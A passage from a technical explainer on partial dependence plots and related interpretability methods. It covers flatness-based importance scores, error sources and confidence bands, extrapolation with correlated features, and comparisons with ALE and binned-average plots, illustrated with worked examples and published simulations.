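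Greenwell and colleagues tried the score on a gradient boosting model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, using a dataset with 79 features. In cross-validation, the model explained about 92% of the variation in the logarithm of the price. Boosted trees have a built-in importance measure, which adds up how much the splits on each feature improve the fit. Overall quality, neighbourhood and living area ranked in the top three by both measures, but the order of neighbourhood and living area differed. Pool quality, the number of kitchens and the area of low-quality floor space were among the least important features by the built-in measure, and their curves were relatively flat.

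No tree split on two other features, the type of street and the available utilities, so their importance by the trees' own measure was exactly zero. We can be certain that the model doesn't use them because we can inspect the trees. Their curves alone couldn't show this, because the curve for pool quality is also nearly flat and the model does use that feature.

The score also works well for linear models. Greenwell and colleagues generated 1,000 observations from

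$$Y = 1 + 3X_1 - 5X_2 + \text{noise},$$

with both features independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The true curves are lines with slopes 3 and −5, so the scores should be about $3/\sqrt{12} = 0.87$ and $5/\sqrt{12} = 1.44$, with a ratio of 1.67. The article gives 1.48 for $X_1$ and 0.90 for $X_2$ and a ratio of 1.65 in favour of $X_2$. The labels of the two scores appear to be swapped, since the ratio is only correct if $X_2$ has the larger one.

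In a harder test, they trained a small neural network on a function of five features and also gave it five irrelevant ones. The score ranked the five real features highest, while two older methods that calculate importance from the network's weights each ranked an irrelevant feature above a real one. The function includes an interaction, $10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)$, but both features lie between 0 and 1, so the sine is never negative and the effects don't cancel. The true curve for $x_1$ rises by about 7 before falling slightly. The test therefore doesn't show how the score performs when an interaction flattens the curve.

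In the simulated example with cancelling slopes, only $X_1$ has a score above zero (about 0.115, its slope of 0.2 times its standard deviation of 0.577), even though $X_2$ and $X_3$ together account for more than 99% of the variance in the model's output. An analyst who used the score to decide which features to drop would drop $X_2$ and $X_3$ and keep $X_1$, which hardly affects the output.

The score can also be too high because, as Molnar notes, it gives a value that occurs in one row the same weight as a value that occurs in many. If a feature is 0 in 999 rows and 1 in a single row, and the curve is 10 higher at 1 than at 0, the score is 7.1. Greenwell and colleagues also warn that outliers can cause abnormally large fluctuations in the curve. They suggest replacing the standard deviation with a more robust measure, such as the median absolute deviation, or the average over rows with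 a median or trimmed mean.

Taking the median over the rows and scoring the curve by its median absolute deviation make the score less sensitive to outliers, but also to real effects. A rule that affects 1% of the rows can disappear from the curve. If a curve is at 0 for seven grid values and at 10 for the other three, its median absolute deviation is zero, so this large step would get the same score as a flat line.

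The score remains available in vip, an R package for measuring feature importance. *Variable Importance Plots* (Greenwell and Boehmke, 2020) describes it as a measure of the "flatness" of each feature's effect, based on either partial dependence curves or the curves of individual rows. The package's current manual, r-universe's *Variable Importance Plots* (2026), warns that the results can be misleading when there are interactions. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a feature, but a high score proves use under the same conditions as a sloped curve does.

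### Training a model to match a given curve

Instead of reading the curve after training, one can decide beforehand what it should look like. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, train neural networks to minimize

$$(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{prediction error}+\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big(\widehat{PD}_j(v_m)-t(v_m)\Big)^2.$$

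The first part of the loss is the prediction error, measured as the mean squared error on the training data. The second part is the mean squared gap between the network's curve and a target curve $t$ at $M$ chosen values, weighted by $\lambda$. An expert supplies the target's general shape, such as a logarithm, and the program can estimate its scale and height during training.

In one of their experiments, networks predict the strength of concrete from its age and seven ingredients. With 100 training samples or fewer, requiring a logarithmic curve for age reduced the prediction error, especially when there were few samples. They also trained networks only on concrete up to 15 days old and tested them on 706 older samples. When they imposed the curve at evenly spaced ages over the whole range, the networks predicted nearly as well as those whose training data included older concrete. Imposing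 it only at the ages in the training data helped somewhat when there were enough training samples, but with fewer samples the advantage disappeared, and the predictions even became worse than without the curve.

Claes and colleagues also tried a deliberately wrong target, a square root instead of a logarithm. On concrete of ages covered by the training data, these networks predicted no better than unconstrained ones, but on older concrete they did almost as well as the networks given the logarithm. The networks' curves roughly followed whichever target they were given. The curve of such a network is therefore not independent evidence of how concrete hardens, because its shape is partly the expert's assumption. Good predictions on new data don't confirm the exact shape either.

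The constraint controls only the average prediction over the training rows at the chosen values, and only approximately, because training can leave a gap between the curve and its target if this lowers the prediction error. The network can still include any function of the features that averages to zero over the rows at each of these values. This matters most if the target is flat. Suppose an insurer wants a pricing model to ignore age and trains it to have a flat curve for age. If half of the customers live in cities and half in the countryside, the model can add 200 dollars to young drivers' prices in cities and subtract 200 dollars in the countryside, and still match the target perfectly. If the training data contain this pattern, learning it also lowers the prediction error.

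A sloping target is a stronger requirement, because a network whose curve slopes must use the feature. Claes and colleagues expect this to help when two features are correlated, because it would stop the network from relying on the other feature instead. For effects that cancel in the average, they propose constraining the curves of individual rows in future work. With a flat target for every row, the insurer's model could no longer offset a surcharge in the city with a discount in the countryside.

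## What a noisy or jagged curve shows

Most partial dependence curves have small steps and bumps or a slight tilt, and the reader has to decide whether to take these seriously. Often none of this is noise. If the rows and the model are fixed, and the model always gives the same output for the same input, the calculation has no random error, so running it again gives exactly the same bumps.

### Steps in the model and steps in the world

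Suppose a model made of decision trees predicts rents, and its curve for floor area rises steadily except for a jump of 15 euros between 60 and 61 square metres. Some of the trees have thresholds in this interval, so the average prediction for the flats in the dataset is 15 euros higher when their floor area is set to 61 square metres than when it is set to 60. Smoothing the curve would hide this behavior of the model.

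Actual rents may not jump at this point. The training program chooses the thresholds to suit the training data, so other data could move the jump or remove it. The curve's shape also depends on the type of model, and a smooth curve is not necessarily closer to the truth than a jagged one. In *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms*, Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022) trained random forests, neural networks and XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on simulated data so that they could compare each curve with the true one. When the true curve was a parabola, the neural networks followed it closely and XGBoost had some difficulty with its smoothness. When the true curve had jumps or sharp turns, XGBoost did better, and the neural networks tended to round off the corners.

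The curve has random error only if something in the calculation could have turned out differently. The rows may be a sample from a larger population, retraining might produce a different model, or the outputs may be random, as when a language model samples its text.

### Four parts of the error

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, split the error of a partial dependence curve into four parts. They measure it against the curve of the true function $f^*$, which gives the expected real outcome for each combination of features. Write $PD^*_j$ for this true curve, $PD_j$ for the fitted model's curve over the whole population, and $\widehat{PD}_j$ for the estimate from $n$ rows. Averaged over many training runs and many samples of rows, the squared error at a feature value $v$ is

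$$E\Big[\big(\widehat{PD}_j(v)-PD^*_j(v)\big)^2\Big]=(\text{model bias}+\text{estimation bias})^2+\text{model variance}+\text{estimation variance}.$$

| Part | What it measures | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Model bias | Average gap between the model's population curve and the true curve | The training procedure is right on average |
| Estimation bias | Average gap between the estimate and the same model's population curve | The rows played no part in training |
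| Model variance | How much the curve changes when we retrain the model | Retraining always gives the same curve |
| Estimation variance | How much the curve changes when we draw other rows | The rows are the whole population |

A straight line fitted to a U-shaped relationship has model bias, and no amount of data removes it. Heiß and colleagues show that the curve's model bias at $v$ equals the model's own bias there, averaged over the other features. Errors in opposite directions can therefore cancel, and a model that is wrong for most inputs can still have the correct curve. They also show that, when the curve is computed on rows not used for training, its model variance is at most the average variance of the individual predictions. So the curve may be fairly stable even if retraining changes many individual predictions considerably.

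Model bias concerns the true function and model variance concerns other training runs, so neither matters to somebody who only wants to know how one particular model behaves. Estimation bias can arise if the curve is computed from the model's training rows, and using other rows avoids it. Estimation variance matters only if that person wants to know about inputs beyond the rows in the dataset.

### Why sampling noise is a sign of interaction

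The estimation variance follows from the way the curve is computed. Its height at $v$ is the mean of $n$ outputs, one per row. As $v$ varies, the outputs for one row trace out that row's individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. If the rows are independent draws from the population, the variances of their outputs add up, and dividing the sum by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[\widehat{PD}_j(v)\big]=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}\big[f(v,X_{-j}^{(i)})\big]=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[f(v,X_{-j})\big]}{n}.$$

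The estimation variance is the variance of the ICE curves at $v$, divided by the number of rows. For example, if we set every flat's floor to 3 and the predicted rents have a standard deviation of 300 euros, the average over 900 flats has a typical error of $300/\sqrt{900} = 10$ euros.

Much of this error may be unrelated to the floor. A sample that happens to include many large flats has higher predicted rents on every floor, which moves the whole curve up without changing its shape. We can remove such shifts by centring each curve, here by subtracting its average height over the grid.

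If the feature has no interactions, the model has the form $f = h(x_j) + r(x_{-j})$, and the estimated curve is $h(v)$ plus the sample mean of $r$. That mean is the same at every $v$, so centring removes it and leaves $h(v)$ minus its average over the grid. The centred curve therefore doesn't depend on the rows, and a single row would give its exact shape. If the feature does have interactions, the ICE curves differ in shape, and the variance of the centred curve is the variance of the centred ICE curves divided by $n$. Heiß and colleagues conclude that the estimation variance of a centred curve comes only from interactions that involve the plotted feature.

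Suppose we keep the model fixed, compute the centred curve on two random halves of the dataset, and get a slight rise from one half and a slight fall from the other. The different shapes prove that the model uses the feature in an interaction, even though people would usually read such slopes as noise around no effect. If the model ignored the feature, both curves would be exactly flat.

In the simulated example where the slopes for $X_2$ cancel, chance typically tilts the curve for $X_2$ by $5/\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.16$ with 1,000 rows, where 5 is the standard deviation of the rows' slopes. The curve for $X_1$ has a real slope of 0.2, so the two features look about equally unimportant on a single plot, and in about one sample in five the curve for $X_2$ is steeper. We can tell them apart by drawing the curves for several samples. $X_1$ has no interactions, so its slope is 0.2 every time, while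 the slope for $X_2$ might be 0.1, then −0.2, then 0.05. This variation is harder to see in a larger dataset, because the typical slope for $X_2$ falls to 0.016 with 100,000 rows.

The noise in this example tilts the line but doesn't make it jagged, because the program uses the same rows at every grid value and neighbouring heights share the same error. If the program drew new rows for each grid value, each height would have its own error. The other features make the output vary with a standard deviation of about 2.9, so each height on the curve for $X_1$ would be off by about 0.09, enough to produce a visible zigzag on a line that rises by only 0.4 in total. A feature that the model ignores would get the same kind of zigzag, so the zigzag isn't evidence of interaction.

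Random outputs have a similar effect. If repeated runs on the same input vary with a standard deviation of 3, they add an independent error of about $3/\sqrt{1000} = 0.09$ at each grid value of a curve averaged over 1,000 rows. Averaging several runs per input reduces this error. Differences between samples can be used as evidence of interaction only after this noise has been removed or measured.

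### Training rows or held-out rows

Some analysts prefer to compute the plot from the training rows because there are more of them. Others prefer held-out rows, which the model did not see in training, because the model may have overfit the training rows. In theory, held-out rows are better because only they guarantee zero estimation bias. Heiß and colleagues ran simulations to find out how much the choice matters in practice.

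They generated data from three known functions, each with two additional features that had no effect. One function was $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9. Another was the test function

$$10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.5)^2+10x_4+5x_5,$$

and the third was a formula from the physics of wave interference. They trained two types of model: XGBoost, and a generalized additive model (GAM) made of smooth functions of single features and pairs of features. Each came in a well-tuned version and a version that they deliberately made to overfit, so that it did well on the training data and worse on new data. With datasets of 1,250 and 10,000 rows, they repeated every combination 30 times on new data.

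For each dataset, the curve was computed in three ways. The first method trained a model on all the rows and used the same rows for the curve. The second trained a model on 80% of the rows and used the remaining 20% for the curve. The third was five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models, each on four fifths of the rows, computes each model's curve on the remaining fifth, and averages the five curves.

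The choice of rows affected the bias much less than the type of model did. For the tuned XGBoost model of the correlated data with 10,000 rows, the bias in the curve for $x_1$ was 0.414 on training rows, 0.420 on held-out rows and 0.422 with cross-validation. These errors are large, since the true centred curve is a line with a slope of 1 and $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 1. The tuned GAM had a bias of only 0.021 to 0.023 on the same task.

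The variance depended more on the rows. The following table shows it for the curve of $x_1$ in the test function with the sine, with overfitted XGBoost models and datasets of 1,250 rows. The model variance is the total variance minus the estimation variance.

| Method | Total variance | Model variance | Estimation variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rows | 0.0862 | 0.0833 | 0.0029 |
| Held-out rows | 0.1120 | 0.0974 | 0.0146 |
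| Cross-validation | 0.0460 | 0.0432 | 0.0028 |

The held-out set has a fifth of the rows and five times the estimation variance, as the formula predicts. But in all three cases most of the variance comes from retraining, and cross-validation roughly halves it by averaging five models. For the tuned version, the totals were much closer, at 0.0217, 0.0280 and 0.0190.

Heiß and colleagues conclude that using the training rows is empirically safe and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a good alternative, especially for models that overfit. They tested problems with few features and two types of model, neither a neural network. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to held-out rows, because setting them aside left less data for training. Someone who receives a finished model doesn't have to give up training data and can compute the curve on any suitable rows.

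The cross-validated curve is an average over five models, none of which is the one in use. If only one of the five uses a feature, the averaged curve may slope even though the model in use ignores that feature. Checking a particular model requires running that model.

The simulations also confirm the link between noise and interactions. Heiß and colleagues computed curves directly from the true test function, using between 10 and a million rows. The error for $x_1$ fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rows. The error for $x_4$, which has no interactions in the formula, was negligible even with the smallest samples.

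The difference was less clear in the trained models. In the tuned XGBoost models, the estimation variance on training rows was 0.0008 for $x_1$ and 0.0001 for $x_4$. In the overfitted models, it was 0.0029 for both. XGBoost probably learned interactions that the true function doesn't have, as Heiß and colleagues also suggest. If so, noise in the curve for $x_4$ is evidence of an interaction in the model, but not of one in the world.

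Accumulated local effects curves need more data. They add up local changes, each averaged over only the rows in a narrow interval of the feature, and a small held-out set may leave two or three rows per interval. For $x_1$ and the tuned XGBoost models, the total variance of these curves rose from 0.0337 on training rows to 0.0937 on held-out rows.

### What a confidence band covers

Some plots show a shaded band around the curve. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes bands for a fixed model from bands that include the effect of retraining.

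The band for a fixed model comes from the spread of the ICE curves. At each grid value it is

$$\widehat{PD}_j(v)\pm t\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(f\big(v,x_{-j}^{(i)}\big)-\widehat{PD}_j(v)\Big)^2},$$

where $t$ is about 1.96 for a 95% band with many rows. One can also redraw the rows many times with replacement, a method called the bootstrap, and see how much the curve varies. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) mentions bootstrap intervals for these plots as well as bands from retrained models. As long as the model stays the same, a bootstrap band answers the same question as the formula, namely how far the curve might be from the same model's curve over the whole population.

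This band is a poor guide to whether the curve is flat, because it includes shifts of the whole curve. In the simulated example with 1,000 rows, the curve for $X_1$ rises from −0.2 to 0.2, and the band extends about 0.18 above and below it. The slope is exactly 0.2 in every sample, and only the height of the line is uncertain. But a horizontal line almost fits inside the band, so a reader could easily conclude that the slope might be due to chance. To judge the slope, it's better to compute the difference between two heights within each row and put the interval around the average difference. For $X_1$, this interval has zero width. For the difference between the two ends of the $X_2$ curve, it extends about 0.6 to either side, which reveals the interaction.

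A band that includes retraining requires several models. Molnar and colleagues train the same type of model $m$ times on resampled data, compute each model's curve on the rows left out of its training, and average the curves. They estimate the variance of this average as

$$\left(\frac{1}{m}+c\right)\cdot\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{d=1}^{m}\Big(\widehat{PD}{}^{(d)}_j(v)-\overline{PD}_j(v)\Big)^2,$$

where $\widehat{PD}{}^{(d)}_j$ is the curve of model $d$ and $\overline{PD}_j$ is the average curve. With new data for every model, $c$ would be zero. In practice the models share much of their training data and therefore resemble each other more than independently trained models would. To correct for this, Molnar and colleagues set $c$ to the number of left-out rows divided by the number of training rows, a rule that Nadeau and Bengio proposed in 2003 for estimates of prediction error. With 15 models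 and 63.2% of the rows for training, the correction makes the band about three times as wide.

Molnar and colleagues tested the bands on simulated data with linear models, single decision trees and random forests. A 95% band should contain the value it estimates 95% of the time. Without the correction, the bands did so only 33% to 59% of the time, depending on the setting. With it, they did so 80% to 98% of the time. Molnar and colleagues call the correction rough because it assumes that the similarity between two models depends only on how many rows they share. They recommend about 15 retrained models. Many more make the band too narrow, since resampling the same data adds no new information.

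Some types of model, such as Gaussian processes, provide uncertainty estimates that can be used to compute a band without retraining. In another simulation by Molnar and colleagues, these bands had a coverage of 66% to 71% for Gaussian processes and 34% to 35% for linear models, compared with 95% to 97% for the corrected bands from retraining. They attribute the gap to the sampling of rows, which the models' uncertainty estimates do not account for. The low coverage for linear models is less serious than it sounds, because a linear model without product terms has no interactions. Different rows can therefore only move its curve up or down, and centring removes that error.

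The two bands can differ greatly on real data. The article's earlier version, *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data* (2021), uses a random forest to predict the quality of 1,599 wines. For alcohol content, the band from retraining was wider than the band for a fixed model, particularly at very low and very high alcohol levels, where the retrained models differed most. Computing the curve on more rows would narrow the fixed model's band without reducing the differences between the retrained models. Molnar and colleagues warn that the narrower band can create a false sense of confidence.

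The appropriate band depends on the purpose. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish auditing a model from learning about the world through it, and criticize interpretability research for often conflating the two. An auditor of one insurance pricing model needs at most the band for a fixed model. If the insurer retrains the model every year, the auditor should also examine retrained versions, because a tree that never splits on a feature this year may do so next year with slightly different data. A scientist who wants to know how alcohol relates to wine quality needs the band from retraining, but even that band leaves out model bias, because the coverage figures refer to the average curve the training procedure produces, and this average can be wrong.

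### Weak features

Model bias is a particular problem for features with small effects. Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues at Wells Fargo simulated a yes/no outcome that depended on 30 features, and added 20 features that had no effect. The 30 features formed three groups that used the same formula with different weights, so the groups accounted for about 60%, 30% and 10% of the total importance. The researchers could therefore compare features whose true relationship to the outcome differed only in strength.

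The weaker the feature, the further its estimated curve was from the true one. This held for all three types of model and most clearly for random forests, even with 500,000 rows. Correlation between the features made the curves worse. In a similar simulation with 50,000 rows, Liu and colleagues trained each type of model on ten different datasets and found that bias contributed more to the curves' error than variance did. The curve of a weak feature lost some of its distinctive shape in much the same way each time. A band from retraining would not reveal this error, because the retrained models produce similar curves.

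Part of the reason is that a decision tree chooses the feature that improves the fit most at each split, so weak features appear only deep in the tree, or not at all if the tree stops early. Liu and colleagues also found that tree models overestimate low values and underestimate high ones, which pulls the ends of the curves towards the middle. In one simulation where the true curve was a parabola, the random forest flattened it severely with both 50,000 and 500,000 rows.

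Random forests also erred in the opposite direction, producing curves that were not flat for features with no effect on the outcome. These false patterns grew stronger as the correlation between features increased. Such a curve still describes the random forest correctly, since the trained model does respond to the feature. Larger samples reduced the problem, but even at 50,000 rows, a small bump for a weak feature may be only a product of training, and a feature with a nearly flat curve may have a real effect.

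## Correlated features and impossible inputs

When features are correlated, overwriting one of them creates inputs that rarely or never occur. The partial dependence curve then partly reflects the model's predictions on those inputs, which may differ a lot from its predictions on real ones.

### Rows that cannot occur

Suppose half of the patients in a hospital's dataset are men, and we plot the partial dependence of predicted risk on pregnancy. The curve's height at "pregnant" is the average prediction after every patient is set to pregnant, so half of the averaged predictions are for pregnant men. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, use this example to criticize all methods that change one feature while holding the others fixed. If the model adds 10 points of risk for pregnant men and nothing for pregnant women, the curve rises by 5 points. That rise proves that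 the model uses pregnancy, but the model never adds those 10 points for a real patient.

Most such combinations are unlikely rather than impossible. Parr and Wilson (2020), in *Partial Dependence through Stratification*, mention apartments with five bathrooms and one bedroom. Grömping separates two problems. Some altered rows make no sense, such as a six-year-old who is 193 cm tall, and nobody needs a prediction for them. Others make sense but have no counterpart in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate. She considers the second problem more important.

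Even ordinary correlations produce many unrealistic rows. Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9. Among real rows with $x_1 = 2$, about 95% have an $x_2$ between 0.93 and 2.67. If we set $x_1 = 2$ in every row of the dataset, only about 17% of the altered rows have an $x_2$ in that range. The other 83% have feature combinations that are rare or absent in real data, and their predictions dominate the average.

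### A simulation with an empty quadrant

Goldstein and colleagues simulated data in which one region is completely empty. The outcome is

$$Y = 10X_1^2 + [X_2 \ge 0] + \text{noise},$$

where both features lie between −1 and 1. A third of the rows have two negative features, a third have only $X_1$ positive, and a third have only $X_2$ positive. No row has both positive.

They trained a random forest on 1,000 observations and drew a separate curve for each row, with a dot at the row's actual value of $X_1$. In rows with positive $X_2$, all the dots were at negative $X_1$, so the forest had no data where both features were positive. The curves for these rows still continued the parabola to the right of zero, rising roughly in proportion to $X_1^2$.

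Here the continuation agrees with the formula, but the data can't show whether the formula holds in the empty quadrant. Compare two hypothetical models. The first is the formula without the noise. The second is the same except that it outputs 1 wherever both features are positive. The two models give identical predictions for every input that can occur. At $X_1 = -1$, both partial dependence curves have a height of $10 + 1/3 \approx 10.3$. At $X_1 = 1$, the first is again at 10.3, whereas the second is at

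$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 = 7.$$

A reader of the second curve would conclude that the model treats positive values of $X_1$ differently from negative ones, but it does so only in the empty quadrant. No accuracy test on real data could distinguish these models. Researchers have also built models whose partial dependence curves look neutral even though the models do not treat real inputs neutrally.

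### How models behave outside their data

Different types of model extrapolate differently. Parr and Wilson trained a random forest, a gradient boosting model, a linear regression and a neural network on the same 10,000 New York rental listings, then plotted the partial dependence of rent on the number of bathrooms. The four curves were clearly different. Since the number of bathrooms is correlated with other features, such as the number of bedrooms, each curve includes predictions for kinds of apartment that hardly exist.

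Hooker and Mentch studied the mechanism with an outcome that depends on only one of two correlated features, $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$. They trained random forests on 200 points with a correlation parameter of 0.9 and repeated this 100 times. The forests' output depended almost entirely on $X_1$ close to the data, as it should, but also depended on $X_2$ further away.

A tree predicts the average outcome of the training points in the region where an input falls. Consider an input with high $X_1$ and low $X_2$, where there are no data. In some trees, its region extends to training points where both features are low, so the prediction is low. In others, it extends to points where both are high, so the prediction is high. The forest averages these predictions. If we raise $X_2$, the input moves towards the points where both features are high, and the prediction rises. The partial dependence curve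 for $X_2$ therefore slopes because the forest responds to $X_2$ where there are no data, even though $X_2$ has no effect on the outcome.

Neural networks behaved differently in the same experiment. Their predictions varied much more between training runs outside the data than within it, so a single network's curve can have slopes that another run would not reproduce.

This can happen even with a very large dataset. In *Model Interpretation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on 100,000 simulated rows with five features. The fifth feature had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of −0.985 with the third. The network's $R^2$ (the share of the outcome's variance that it explained) was 0.988, close to the theoretical limit of 0.989. Yet the partial dependence curve for the fifth feature was not flat. Near the data, the network's average response to this feature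 was about zero, so Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the curve's shape to extrapolation.

Extrapolation can also flatten a curve that should slope. Grömping simulated 2,000 rows from

$$Y = 200 + X_1 - 0.5X_2 + 0.1X_1X_2 + \text{noise},$$

with a correlation of −0.9 between the features. She trained a random forest that considered one randomly chosen feature at each split. On the training data, its $R^2$ was 95.3%, against 96.2% for a linear model with the correct formula. Over the whole grid of feature values, including the empty corners, its mean squared error was 336, against 0.04 for the linear model.

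The forest's predictions tended to rise slightly with $X_2$ near the real data, but fell elsewhere. At any value of $X_2$, only a minority of the rows' curves were rising, and the falling curves offset them, so the partial dependence curve was almost flat. Someone who used the curve as a test would conclude that the forest hardly used $X_2$, although it responded to the feature on realistic inputs. Interactions cause this cancellation, as in the earlier examples, but here the forest's errors in the empty corners created much of the interaction.

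Correlation does not distort the curve of a linear regression without product terms, because its slope is always the fitted coefficient. Hooker and Mentch argue that the plot misleads when a flexible model is fitted to correlated features. But simpler models are not always safer. Grömping compared a random forest with a linear model that included product terms, using fuel consumption data for 392 cars. The product terms made large contributions for extreme combinations, such as high horsepower with a small engine, whereas the forest's predictions were flat there. The linear model's partial dependence curve for horsepower differed noticeably from the other curves.

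### Two plots that stay near the data

One way to avoid impossible rows is to overwrite nothing, as in the binned average plot. The height of its curve at $v$ is

$$M_j(v) = E\big[f(X)\mid X_j = v\big].$$

The only difference from partial dependence is that we average over the other features' distribution among inputs with $X_j = v$, rather than in the whole population. At age 80, for example, we average over the blood pressures of eighty-year-olds.

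Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) as an alternative. An ALE curve also uses the rows near each feature value, but it averages changes in the output instead of the output itself:

$$ALE_j(v) = \int_{v_0}^{v} E\left[\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial x_j}\,\Big|\, X_j = z\right]dz + \text{constant}.$$

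The derivative is the rate at which the output changes when only feature $j$ changes. The formula averages this rate over the inputs near $z$, then adds up the averages from the lower end of the range, $v_0$, to $v$. Since many models have no usable derivative, programs work with small differences:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with similar numbers of rows.
2. For each row in an interval, run the model twice, once with the feature at the interval's lower end and once at its upper end. Leave the other features alone.
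3. Average the differences between the two outputs within each interval.
4. Add up these averages from left to right and centre the resulting curve.

In a rent model, one interval might run from 50 to 60 square metres. The program takes only the flats in this interval and predicts each one's rent with the area set to 50 and then to 60. If the average difference is 80 euros, the curve rises by 80 over the interval. If the average difference for flats between 60 and 70 square metres is 70 euros, the curve rises by another 70 over the next interval. Because each flat's area changes only within its own interval, the program does not predict the rent of a studio at 200 square metres.

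Apley and Zhu point out that ALE also takes fewer runs of the model than partial dependence. It needs two per row, however many intervals there are. With 1,000 rows and 50 grid values, ALE takes 2,000 runs and partial dependence takes 50,000. ALE's drawbacks include greater sampling error and the need for the feature's values to have an order. Grömping notes that somebody has to choose an order for categories such as colours before the differences can be added up.

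### Three answers for one model

We can see how much the plots differ by applying them to $f = x_1x_2$, where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5. Inputs with a given $x_1$ then have an average $x_2$ of $0.5x_1$.

The partial dependence curve is $x_1\cdot E[X_2] = 0$, flat as for any product of two features with a mean of zero.

For the binned average, we use the average $x_2$ among inputs with the given $x_1$. That average is $0.5x_1$, so the binned average is $x_1\cdot 0.5x_1 = 0.5x_1^2$, which rises by 2 from $x_1 = 0$ to $x_1 = 2$.

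For the ALE curve, we start with the derivative of the output with respect to $x_1$, which is $x_2$. Its average among inputs with $x_1 = z$ is $0.5z$, and adding this up from 0 to 2 gives

$$\int_0^2 0.5z\,dz = 1.$$

The following table shows the change between the same two values for other correlations, which we write as $\rho$.

| Plot | Curve | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
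| Partial dependence | $0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Binned average | $\rho x_1^2$ | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| ALE | $\rho x_1^2/2$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The middle column follows from a general result. If the features are independent, the other features have the same distribution near any value of $x_1$ as in the whole population, so all three curves are equal up to a constant. ALE therefore doesn't prevent opposite effects from cancelling. In the earlier example with slopes of 5 and −5, each interval contains about equal numbers of rows with each slope, so the ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence curve.

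Liu, Chen and colleagues show why the ALE plot and the binned average differ. Between inputs with $x_1 = 0$ and inputs with $x_1 = 2$, the average output changes partly because $x_1$ changes and partly because $x_2$ changes with it. ALE includes only the first part. In this example each part contributes 1, so the binned average shows a total of 2.

They recommend drawing the partial dependence, ALE and binned average curves on the same axes. If the curves coincide, the feature probably has little correlation with the others. If only the binned average differs, the features are correlated, but the plotted feature's effect on the prediction is mainly additive. If partial dependence and ALE also disagree, the cause is an interaction with a correlated feature, extrapolation, or both.

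### Which slopes prove that the model uses the feature

A binned average plot can slope even when the model does not use the feature. Suppose the model is $f = x_1$, and $x_2$ again has a correlation of 0.5 with $x_1$. Inputs with $x_2 = 2$ have an average $x_1$ of 1, so the binned average for $x_2$ is a line with slope 0.5. The partial dependence and ALE curves for $x_2$ are flat, because changing $x_2$ alone never changes the output.

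Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same in a network trained on the target $x_1^2 + x_2$ plus noise, with a third feature nearly equal to $-x_1$. The binned average plot showed a strong relationship between the third feature and the predictions, while the other two curves were close to flat.

An ALE slope proves that the model uses the plotted feature, as a partial dependence slope does, because each difference in step 2 compares two inputs that differ only in that feature. These inputs are also close to real ones as long as the intervals are narrow. An ALE slope is therefore better evidence than a partial dependence slope that the model uses the feature on realistic inputs.

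But an ALE curve can be flat even when the model responds to the feature outside the data. If a model reacts to $x_1$ only when it is far above $x_2$, and no row in the dataset is close to meeting that condition, the ALE curve for $x_1$ is flat, while the partial dependence curve may slope. The ALE curve suits someone who cares only about inputs like those in the dataset, but someone worried about unusual future inputs would also want to know about the slope in the partial dependence curve.

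A binned average can also be flat for a feature that the model uses. This happens with suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the target but help the model to predict it. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) start from a simple case with target $z$. The first feature is the target plus a disturbance, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the second is the disturbance alone, $x_2 = \eta$. The target can't be predicted from $x_2$ alone, but the model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers it perfectly. An engineer can clean up a speech recording in the same way, by subtracting the sound from a second microphone that picks up only the background noise.

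They then derive the curves for a more general version, in which the two features have disturbances with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best model is linear, and its partial dependence curves are

$$PD_1 = \alpha x_1, \qquad PD_2 = -\alpha\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}\,x_2,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive scaling factor. With $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, one of the settings in the article, the slopes are 0.70 and −0.71. The suppressor has the slightly steeper curve. Its binned average is exactly flat, because inputs with a high $x_2$ also tend to have a high $x_1$, and the two contributions cancel.

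Wilming and colleagues consider the slope a flaw of partial dependence. By their definition, a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target, and they worry that people who see an importance score will assume such an association. A doctor might look for a disease mechanism behind a feature that only corrects a measurement error. But the slope is correct about what the model uses, and the flat binned average is misleading about it, because the model subtracts the suppressor and would make worse predictions without it.

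### The dispute over ALE

Apley and Zhu proposed making ALE plots a standard part of supervised learning software, mainly because partial dependence is unreliable when features are highly correlated. Grömping accepts that extrapolation is a severe problem for flexible models, but calls ALE plots defective for a different reason.

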